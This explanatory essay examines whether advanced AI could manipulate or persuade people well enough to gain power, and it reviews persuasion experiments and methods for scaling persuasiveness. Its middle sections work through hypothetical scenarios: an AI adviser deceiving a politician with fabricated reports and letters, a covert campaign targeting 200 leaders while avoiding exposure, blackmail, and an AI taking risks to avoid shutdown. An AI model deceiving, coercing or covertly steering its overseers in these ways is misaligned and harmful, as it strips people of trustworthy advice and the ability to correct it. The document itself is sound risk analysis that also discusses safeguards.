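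But intelligence is only part of why adults have power over children. Adults are also bigger, they control the food and the front door, and children are used to obeying them. Even with these advantages, many clever parents cannot get a child to eat vegetables. Adults also have defences that children lack, such as experience of being cheated, friends to consult and laws that let them cancel a contract. The analogy makes it plausible that a large gap in understanding would leave people open to exploitation, but we cannot infer from it how large the gap would have to be.

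Bengio and colleagues also mention Go, a board game in which AI programs beat the best players with strategies that no human had foreseen. They suggest that an AI could find equally unfamiliar ways to manipulate people, which existing defences would not prepare us for. However, a Go program can practise against itself millions of times under fixed rules, and an AI has no equally good way to practise manipulating people.

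### The AI box

The "AI box" game is meant to test whether a mind can talk its way out of confinement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could end the world, devised it to answer people who thought a dangerous AI would be harmless if it could only send text. One player plays an AI locked in a computer, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who can release it by typing an agreed phrase. Under the rules summarized in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, they talk by text for two hours. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper wins by holding out until the time is up.

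*AI-Box Experiment*, a hobbyist's web page, reports that the AI side won three of the five original games, in which a person playing an AI tries to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a pseudonymous player, Tuxedage, reported further wins and proposed changes to the rules. These results seem to support the worry that, if ordinary people can sometimes talk their way out in two hours, a far more intelligent system with months to try and detailed knowledge of its gatekeeper should succeed more often.

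The games are weak evidence for this, because the gatekeepers knew they were typing to another person and that nothing would happen if they gave in. Real prisoners are often as intelligent as their guards and have far longer than two hours, yet they rarely talk their way out. The players were volunteers with an interest in the subject, and there have been too few games to estimate how often a typical gatekeeper would give in. The players in the original games also agreed to keep their conversations secret, so nobody else can check what persuaded the gatekeepers who gave in.

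Some wins may depend on what the rules let players invent. The AI player may announce a cure for cancer, for example, and the gatekeeper has to accept that it is real within the game. One reader in *About the AI box experiment* objected that the AI player could just as well announce a text that makes the gatekeeper's brain agree to a release. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, by contrast, a player describes losing a lot of time to the details of imaginary nanobots. The games suggest that a few people will give in to a human persuader when little is at stake, but they provide almost no evidence about a guard who believes the danger is real.

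### Deferring to a good adviser

Another argument doesn't assume that the AI has any unusual skill in persuasion. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay, says it is a mistake to picture an AI persuader as a salesman. Its example is a politician whose AI adviser is nearly always right. When she ignores its warning about an infrastructure bill, her state spends $40 million on emergency repairs and her approval rating collapses. The AI then spends hours helping her recover, and she learns to listen to it.

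One day the AI tells her, falsely, that a long-serving human adviser is working against her. Over the next month, her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank publishes a report with graphs showing that his advice has been poor, and constituents write to demand action on something he told her to ignore. These seem to come from separate sources, but the AI fabricated the report, wrote some of the letters and made sure she saw the rest. When she asks for arguments in the adviser's defence, it gives her the weakest ones available. She may have no more reason to doubt the claim about the adviser than the many other surprising things the AI has told her, most of which turned out to be true.

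Deferring to an AI adviser is usually in an official's interest. Suppose she makes 500 decisions a year and gets 80 per cent of them right on her own, but would get 98 per cent right by following the AI. Deferring would reduce her mistakes from 100 a year to 10. If one of those 10 resulted from a deliberate lie, she would still make far fewer mistakes than a rival who ignored the AI, although that lie could do more harm than the other mistakes combined. Checking all of the AI's advice would protect her, but it would also slow her down, and she might lose her job to someone who checks less.

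The essay assumes that the AI is trying hard to deceive people and that its developers have failed to train this out of it. It also assumes that the AI is better than people at every job that can be done remotely and makes AI research a hundred times faster. The essay predicts that such a system could convince people of claims that are somewhat strange but possible, like the one about the disloyal adviser, but not that 1 + 1 = 3. The AI would need to be only as persuasive as an ordinary colleague, because people would believe it on the basis of its record. A weaker form of the problem already exists. As one reader of the essay pointed out, police in England banned Israeli football fans from a match and cited a previous visit by the team that an AI had made up. Nobody was trying to manipulate the police, but the case shows that officials can act on an AI's false claim without checking it.

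Another reader objected that the essay describes reliance on competence, not persuasion. Governments already depend on technical advisers who exaggerate threats in their own field or have political biases. These advisers are influential, but few people would call them extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. The reader expected AI advisers to cause similar problems unless events became too complicated for leaders to understand, even with help from advisers who disagreed with one another. The problem then would be how to build trustworthy advisers, and calling it "persuasion" would distract from that.

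The essay's author replied that an AI might not need to be very good at persuasion, because its influence would come mostly from trust and control over information. Human advisers have had limited power partly because each could reach only a few decision-makers, who still did most of the important thinking themselves. An AI might advise a whole government, summarise the documents its members read and prepare the arguments they hear against the AI's own advice. The reader accepted that people would be strongly tempted to defer to such capable systems on every question of strategy, but still thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it.

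The objection is right about the cause, but the danger is no smaller. If the politician dismisses an honest adviser because the AI lied to her, it has deceived her and so manipulated her in the sense used here, however little eloquence it needed. The distinction matters more for measurement, because a test of how well a chatbot persuades strangers in ten minutes would show very little about a system whose influence comes from two years of good advice. It also affects which safeguards would help. The essay suggests using separate AI systems to check each other's claims, and preventing copies of one system from sharing a large memory across a government. Both would make it harder for a single false story to reach someone from six apparently independent sources, though neither would make the system less eloquent.

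### A few people may be enough

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI without capable robots would need people to act for it in the physical world, but would not need to persuade many of them. Where power is concentrated, it can influence a leader, who then gives orders to everyone else. For example, it might offer a dictator new technology in return for building more data centres. The heads of AI companies could also be tempting targets, since they control products with hundreds of millions of users and may think well of systems they helped create.

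The AI would not need a high chance of success with any one person. Suppose it approaches 200 powerful people and has a 1 per cent chance with each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 200 refuse is about 13 per cent (0.99^200), so the chance that at least one agrees is about 87 per cent. An expert-plus system would be persuasive enough to do this, and an ordinary human con artist with enough time might be too.

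But this leaves out the risk of discovery. Bengio and colleagues note that people who cannot be persuaded may learn part of the plan. Suppose each failure has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the whole campaign and ending it. Each attempt then has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 4.95 per cent chance of exposure. Otherwise, the AI moves on to the next person. The chance of succeeding before exposure is 1 divided by 5.95, or about 17 per cent. Such a campaign would last about 17 attempts on average, so having 200 possible targets instead of 100 would hardly help.

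Greater skill or secrecy would help much more. If the chance of success with each person rose from 1 to 10 per cent, the chance of succeeding before exposure would rise from 17 to about 69 per cent. If the chance with each person stayed at 1 per cent but only 1 failure in 100 led to exposure, the chance of succeeding before exposure would be about 49 per cent. Bengio and colleagues write that an AI might reduce the risk of exposure by building trust before asking for anything, or by nudging someone who is already choosing between two options towards the one it prefers, which would leave little for the person to report. They add that an AI might accept a high risk of discovery if it expected its operators to shut it down or replace it anyway.

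The attempts may also be less independent than the calculation assumes. For example, there might be an even chance that the AI's approach works on nobody, and otherwise a 2 per cent chance that it works on each person. The average chance is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts falls from 87 to about 49 per cent, even without any risk of exposure. The AI may also need more than one success. If the 200 people worked in 100 pairs and both members of a pair had to approve a dangerous step, independent 1 per cent chances would give the AI only about a 1 per cent chance of winning over both members of at least one pair. This is a strong argument for requiring two signatures, though the protection would be weaker if both people relied on the same AI adviser.

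The AI could also use means other than argument. Bengio and colleagues mention that a system with hacking skills might obtain blackmail material or money, and in a 2026 test an AI agent pressured a software maintainer. The discussion in *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, which describes an informal experiment, includes the view that bribery and blackmail are the most effective forms of persuasion. In the terms used here, blackmail is coercion and a bribe is closer to a purchase. But preventing a takeover requires guarding against coercion and bribery as well as manipulation, so a limit on what words alone can do would offer little protection.

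### "Words don't work that way"

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks there is such a limit. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that even the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. He is also sceptical of AI catastrophe more generally. He paid Yudkowsky $100 in a bet that returns $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030 (Caplan 2017).

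Caplan is probably right about the ten words, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed with him. The example is a good argument against near-total control, but most arguments for rapid change require much less influence than that. An AI adviser with a good record can persuade someone over years of conversation, and it asks for things that seem reasonable. A campaign aimed at 200 leaders can succeed even if it fails with nearly all of them, including everyone as hard to persuade as Caplan.

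A broader version of his point is that intelligence cannot make up for every limit on what a system can do. A brilliant chess player with half the pieces may lose to a mediocre one with a full set. People often do what others want in return for money, status, affection or an exciting evening, and a program that can only talk has few of these to offer. Hypnotists seem to depend on willing subjects, and a car salesman does far better with people who already want a car. If persuasion mostly helps people towards things they already half want, an AI might be excellent at it and still be unable to persuade someone who is firmly opposed.

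This makes the hypnotic degree look unlikely, but an assistant can do more than talk. If it runs someone's business well or helps them win an election, it gives them something they value and may not want to lose. People also sometimes give up careers, savings and families for a cause, usually after months among people who share it rather than after a single speech.

Wiblin replied to Caplan with an argument by Holden Karnofsky, who has written about AI risk, that AI systems would not have to be cleverer than people to be dangerous. The human population grows by about 1 per cent a year, while anyone with enough computers can copy software very quickly, so machines might outnumber people. Caplan said this would not worry him as long as people had programmed the machines to serve human ends, and he expected people to keep some way of switching them off. His confidence therefore depends on who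 controls the machines as well as on the limits of words. He said of nuclear weapons that he worries about the people rather than the weapons, and his argument is less reassuring if the person controlling the machines wants to manipulate everyone else.

### Is human behaviour too unpredictable?

Another objection is that extra intelligence eventually stops helping with persuasion, because people are too unpredictable. Greater skill keeps winning in chess, where the rules are fixed and the results are clear, but a clever child soon plays noughts and crosses as well as anyone can. Sceptics think persuasion is closer to noughts and crosses, since moods, accidents and other people's reactions limit what even a perfect persuader could achieve. The best political forecasters are much better than others only over fairly short periods.

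Famous politicians usually rose to power once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and few are known to have repeated this in very different societies. Rasputin, the mystic who gained great influence over the last Russian emperor and his wife, depended on their belief that he could heal their sick son. Other people at court saw what was happening and murdered him. Among salespeople, finding the right customers and making many attempts seem to matter more than talent beyond a fairly low level. If charismatic leaders mostly owe their success to circumstances, then a system with all their skills would still have to wait for the right ones.

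One reply is that a persuader does not have to predict people far in advance. Unpredictability makes it hard to plan six months of persuasion, but it is much less of an obstacle to steering a conversation already under way. A father cannot say what his toddler will be doing next week, but he can usually get her into her coat by watching how she reacts and trying something else. A chatbot can also adjust after every message, and it may have a lot of information about the person from earlier conversations.

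Another reply is that an AI could back many people and wait. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and most people with similar ambitions never get one. A system that supported a hundred ambitious politicians in different countries could drop those who got nowhere and concentrate on those who did well, so it would not need to know in advance who would succeed. The rapid spread of AI might itself cause mass unemployment or another crisis of the kind in which such people have often come to power.

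Backing many people, however, again increases the risk of exposure. If unpredictability keeps the chance of success with each person low, the AI has to make many attempts, and each failure could expose it. People also adapt. A trick that works on one minister may put the others on guard within a week, whereas a software flaw can be exploited until someone fixes it. These are good reasons to doubt that persuasive skill alone would lead to a sudden takeover.

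The arguments that manipulation would be slow are less convincing for an AI that officials already consult every day. It learns how they react to each answer, and it does not have to approach hundreds of strangers. How soon it could become powerful depends mostly on how soon officials come to rely on it, which may not take long. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and that he wanted leading models on all of the department's networks "very soon".

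## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders

Researchers can test whether a chatbot changes people's minds in a single conversation, and whether a skilled human would have changed them more. It is harder to test what an official would do after two years with a trusted AI adviser.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, note that people in early comparisons of written messages found text by language models at least as persuasive as text by humans, and often more so. Unlike a fixed written message, a chatbot can respond to each person's objections, so Salvi and colleagues had people debate online against either another person or a language model. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared models with people who had a financial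 reason to succeed. Not all results favoured AI or conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which combines many such studies, found no consistent difference between language models and humans, though interactive formats were more persuasive than single messages after accounting for other differences between the studies.

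Conspiracy theories are a hard test of persuasion because believers rarely give them up. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked believers to tell a chatbot their theory and the evidence that had convinced them. The chatbot then argued against that evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect was still there two months later, and participants also became less inclined to believe theories the chatbot had not discussed.

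The chatbot did this almost entirely with true statements. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* summary of the research, which involved 2,190 conspiracy believers, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the chatbot's claims true and none false. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method also works when people think the AI is human, so it does not seem to depend on AI's reputation for neutrality. But a chatbot arguing against a false theory has the facts on its side, and the original study did not compare it with a human who knew the same facts.

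### Voters and campaign adverts

Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and to rely on facts, and participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

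People who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 2 to 4 points out of 100 towards that candidate. Published accounts disagree about who moved further. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports a shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters, while Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved further. Rand told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts.

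The effects were larger when the team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, averaging about ten points according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. Americans may have been harder to move because they had already heard so much about Trump and Harris. Rand told AFP that about one in ten Canadians and Poles changed which candidate they said they would vote for, compared with one in 25 Americans (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). He added that stating an intention is not the same as voting. About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

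Bailey and Torres estimated that the American effect was roughly four times that of the average advert tested in 2016 and 2020. But those adverts were tested on other people in other experiments, which may account for some of the difference. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot, watch a real campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds, or watch an unrelated video.

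Chen and Kalla had worked on the 2025 study in which a chatbot increased support for lower university fees for undocumented immigrants about as much as a campaign advert did. When they asked the same question again in August 2025, four newer chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 points on average, while the advert raised it by 13.5.

The researchers planned a second comparison, on the minimum wage, but the advert failed to load and participants saw a blank page. They instead took the advert's effect from the earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. This gave 5.9 points for the advert and 13.6 for the chatbots. Of the paper's 19,145 participants, 6,157 took part in a later round that had no advert. The direct evidence that chatbots beat adverts therefore comes from one advert on one issue.

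The chatbots also took up more of people's time. In a typical first-round conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words, which take about two and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute, not counting the time the participant spent typing. The advert may well have had more effect per minute of attention, which matters to a campaign that pays for every minute.

Chatbots do not always persuade people better than cheaper alternatives. *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes a trial with nearly 1,300 participants. Chatbots made hesitant parents more willing to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, but standard written health materials worked just as well.

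### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Outperforming an advert is a fairly low bar, because adverts can't respond to objections. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or as a sport. This is the research Clark reported in his newsletter. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion across 18,978 conversations. They published the results in June 2026 and later revised the paper to add a follow-up survey.

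The first three experiments used ten positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and banning social media for under-16s. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. They weren't told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. People in the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers told the persuading models to focus on providing information, because this had worked best in earlier research.

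The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The researchers paid debaters £30 an hour and canvassers £140, and offered the best performers in each group up to £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI. The debaters also chose the ten positions, picking those they expected to argue best.

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
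|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About the top tenth of 1,154 people in a three-week persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international contests, with about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

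The AI's effect was about 12.9 points, roughly one and a half times that of the debaters. The debaters were much more persuasive than ordinary people, so skill and preparation helped, but they closed less than half of the gap between ordinary people and the AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments, in case the averages hid a few exceptional persuaders. They adjusted unusual scores towards the group average, because one person's handful of conversations is a noisy measure of ability. The best person's adjusted effect was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in those experiments. Without the adjustment, three of the 318 scores were significantly higher than the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 such scores if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that any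 of the human persuaders could reliably beat the AI, though someone outside the groups tested might.

The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed (8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 for someone at the 75th). This may be partly because people who already agree strongly have little room to agree more. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

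The models ranged from ChatGPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 to the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive, but one model's success does not show that newer models generally beat older ones. Chen and colleagues tested xAI's Grok 4 in both of their rounds, so it can serve as a rough baseline for comparing OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 did about as well as Grok 4 in August 2025, and its successor, GPT-5, beat Grok 4 by about 4 points that November. However, the margins of error overlap, and in the second round the researchers tried to move people in both directions instead of one. Newer models do seem to be more persuasive, but these experiments cannot reliably show how fast they are improving.

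### Why the AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to help the humans catch up by inviting 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

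Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then limited the AI to about 51 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the fast or the slow version, the result is good evidence that speed and length caused the AI's lead. It is less clear what the extra words did, but Hackenburg and colleagues think they carried more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups of humans and versions of AI, those that made more claims also persuaded more. People who talked to the slower AI rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. They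 also gave lower ratings for enjoying the conversation and feeling understood, but those drops were only about half as large.

The number of claims may not be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 per cent increase, which implies that they made only four or five in total. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but did no better, so the debaters must have made up for this in some other way, perhaps by choosing their claims more carefully. The restriction also changed several things at once, since people had to wait for each reply and had less to read.

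Chen and colleagues found less evidence that information makes chatbots persuasive. Telling their chatbots to rely on information did not raise the average effect. The effect rose for Claude and Grok but fell from 20.4 points to 11.0 for GPT-5. Conversations with more named sources and figures were no more persuasive, but those in which the chatbot urged people to act, for example by signing a petition, had larger effects. These results don't necessarily contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, because all of these chatbots wrote far more than the people they talked to, whatever their instructions. But they suggest that adding statistics is not a reliable way to make a chatbot more persuasive.

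In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. This is not surprising, since few people could check 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one about every 23 seconds. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less so. In the voter study, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. The ability that helped people out of conspiracy theories could therefore also mislead them, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite later research in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt such theories.

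Some rules of the experiment also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the humans could not type while they waited for a reply. Campaign volunteers who answer text messages can normally paste in paragraphs prepared in advance, which might reduce the AI's lead even if the volunteers were no better at arguing.

### Asking for money

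Changing a rating costs a participant nothing, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, while a control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a British firm that had collected £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

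The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, because facts that change opinions do not always change what people do. According to the revised paper, people who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of their bonus than those who had talked to a canvasser, or nearly 15 pence more each. In the version published in June, the lead was 10.8 points, with the AI raising donations by 17.2 points compared with the control group and the canvassers raising them by 6.4. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

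Participants also rated the AI higher on methods nobody had told it to use, such as helping people form a definite plan to give. This makes it less likely that the AI won only because it had better instructions.

The result shows that AI persuasion can change behaviour as well as opinions, but the stakes were very low. Participants could give away at most £1, which the researchers had provided, whereas the firm's earlier donors had given about £36 on average. Someone who gives 15 pence more from a bonus might still refuse to set up a monthly payment, and canvassers might do better face to face than when they have to type.

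### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants to answer the questions again. The typical conversation had taken place about ten months earlier in the first two experiments and about five months earlier in the third. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. About 15 per cent of the AI's original effect remained, compared with about 5 per cent of the humans', but the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

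Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. The researchers could not detect any remaining effect on how much of it participants gave. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, and people who reply to a survey months later may differ from those who don't.

The voter study and the 2025 study of university fees found a similar decline within about five weeks. The conspiracy study is the exception, as its effect lasted at least two months. One possible reason is that people keep hearing both sides of a political question, while few believers in a conspiracy theory are likely to come across a detailed defence of it soon after a detailed rebuttal.

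Effects that fade this fast build up only if people have such conversations repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether further conversations on the same subject would renew the effect, add to it or annoy people.

### Does beating experts amount to superpersuasion?

The results place AI above a strong group of human experts, which is more than the expert-plus degree described earlier requires. But they fall far short of showing that AI can convince most people of almost anything, even though Clark put "superpersuasion" in the title of his newsletter. A 13-point shift would not bring a firm opponent over to the other side. The ten positions were also ones that many British people already hold. Nobody tried to persuade participants to believe something they found absurd or to do something that would seriously harm them.

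The conversations differed from ordinary life in ways that probably helped the AI. Participants were volunteers who earned about £12 an hour, and a typical one spent 14 minutes with the persuader. Outside a paid study, most people would never start such a conversation, and many of the rest would leave early. Text also suited the AI, because debaters and canvassers normally speak, and a person can say far more than 54 words in 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues point to research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, but that research did not test a skilled canvasser on a doorstep.

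The design also leaves out influence that builds up over months. Every persuader was a stranger, so the experiments cannot show whether AI would be more persuasive than a charismatic religious leader, or how much more persuasive an assistant could be after long use.

An AI that wins by making 37 claims in 14 minutes has less of an advantage with a minister who allows each adviser a single page. Yet even at human speed and length, the AI did as well as debaters who had trained for years and then spent eight hours studying its methods. A company could also run thousands of copies of the AI at once, far more than the 43 debaters in that group.

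## Experiments on model size, training and personal targeting

The AI that beat the debaters moved people by about 13 points. For manipulation to become powerful suddenly, a later system would have to do much better within a short time. Developers might achieve this by building larger models, training them to persuade, or giving them better instructions or personal information about the listener. Researchers have tested each of these, mostly on political opinions.

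### Larger models

In spring 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write short messages on ten American political issues and measured how the messages affected the opinions of 25,982 Americans. The smallest model had about 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers learned during training. The largest were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, whose developers keep their sizes secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. The other models were open, meaning anyone can download and modify them, and the researchers gave them all the same extra training in following instructions.

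A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points, so going from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion would help as much as going from 100 billion to 1,000 billion, which takes a hundred times as many new parameters. In direct comparisons, some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as the two largest models. No model was significantly more persuasive than messages the researchers wrote.

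Task completion, meaning whether a model wrote readable text that stayed on the subject and argued for the right side, was the only feature that reliably predicted how persuasive it was. Message length and emotional or moral language, which might have explained the larger models' advantage, did not. A tiny model asked to defend a policy on veterans' healthcare might write about military history instead, or end up opposing the policy. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 on task completion had no estimated effect. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer made a clear difference. The two largest models already had full marks, so they could not become more persuasive by completing the task better.

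The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and it covers only fixed messages of about 200 words. A larger model could still have an advantage in a long conversation, where it must remember objections and answer them. For single messages, the published version of the study predicts even less benefit from larger models. Its best-fitting curve gives a gain of less than 1 point for a model ten times the size of the largest ones, according to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works.

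### What a tenfold increase in computing power adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) then studied conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in experiments covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes. Conversations changed people's views 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message by the same model, and more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The researchers also estimated how much various changes to the AI would increase its persuasiveness.

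| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used in training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times more computing power used in training | 3.2 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A scoring model that picks each reply, added to open models | 2.3 |
| A scoring model that picks each reply, added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
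| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

A fixed gain for each tenfold increase in computing power means steady growth if computing power grows at a steady rate. If developers used five times as much each year as the year before, the yearly gain would be about 1.1 points (5 is about 10 to the power of 0.7, and 0.7 × 1.59 is about 1.1). At that rate, adding 10 points would take nine years and nearly two million times as much computing power. Even a company that obtained a hundred times as much computing power overnight would gain only about 3 points.

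The margin of error on the estimate runs from about 0.75 to 1.5 points a year, which would still be gradual. But the estimate comes from models available by spring 2025, and the pattern might not hold for much more capable ones. The pattern was already weak among models that companies had trained in their own ways. By one estimate, xAI used about 12 times as much computing power for Grok 3 as OpenAI used for GPT-4o, but Grok 3 moved people by 9.1 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8.

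### Training a model to persuade

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, and OpenAI released them less than eight months apart. At 1.1 points a year, growth in computing power would have added about 0.7 points in that time, only a fifth of the difference between the two versions. The researchers attribute the difference to *post-training*, the training that developers give a model after its initial training, though they could not see what OpenAI had changed.

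Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. They trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, but this made little difference. They also trained a second AI model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction.

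The judge raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Growth in computing power would take more than two and a half years to add the same 3 points at the rate calculated above. Many models of this size run on a laptop, so a small group could use one without a large company's permission or safeguards.

However, the judge was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid volunteers. A small group would need substitutes for both the model and the conversations. But if someone published or leaked a good judge and its training examples, nobody else would have to repeat that work.

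Commercial models gained much less from the judge, perhaps because their draft replies were so similar that it had little to choose from. The method therefore mostly helped weak models catch up. The researchers expect a better version could achieve more, since their judge compared only replies written under the same instructions.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had more success with a form of imitation, training another model with 8 billion parameters on persuasive arguments. This increased the model's persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations, usually considered a fairly small difference. Further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added nothing. The 835 participants read fixed texts, and the researchers had not registered their plan in advance. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text in this experiment,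 which conflicts with most other research. The study is weak evidence about which kind of training works best, but it supports the conclusion that cheap training can make a small model more persuasive.

Learning from human conversations is slow because people have to be recruited. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a chatbot instead practised on language models that played listeners. It became much better at persuading them than chatbots that had only received instructions, and the improvement carried over to simulated listeners it had not practised on.

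If simulated listeners reacted as people do, a developer could have a chatbot practice persuasion in millions of conversations a day. The chatbot could then improve very fast, much as Go programs became so strong through practice games. But it might learn tricks that work only on simulations. When Akbulut and colleagues ran their manipulation experiments with both real and simulated participants, the chatbot used manipulative tactics more often with the simulated ones, probably because they behaved differently in conversation. It is not yet known whether this kind of practice makes a chatbot much better at persuading people.

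### Instructions and accuracy

Writing new instructions is even easier than training a model and takes an operator only a few minutes. The British experiments compared eight sets of instructions. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some instructions based on theories of persuasion made the models less effective, including one to ask about the listener's views at length before arguing and one to appeal to the listener's moral values. Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from telling models to use information, so the best wording may depend on the model.

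Whether the model has been told to argue for a side seems to matter more. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), chatbots given that instruction had a large effect, while those that discussed political topics without it had no measurable effect. An owner who changed an assistant's instructions overnight could therefore gain a lot of influence, but only once. A campaign that has already told its chatbot to argue and use evidence gains nothing by repeating the instruction.

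The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this share fell from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent when the model was told to rely on facts and evidence. Adding the judge to open models lowered their share by about 2 percentage points.

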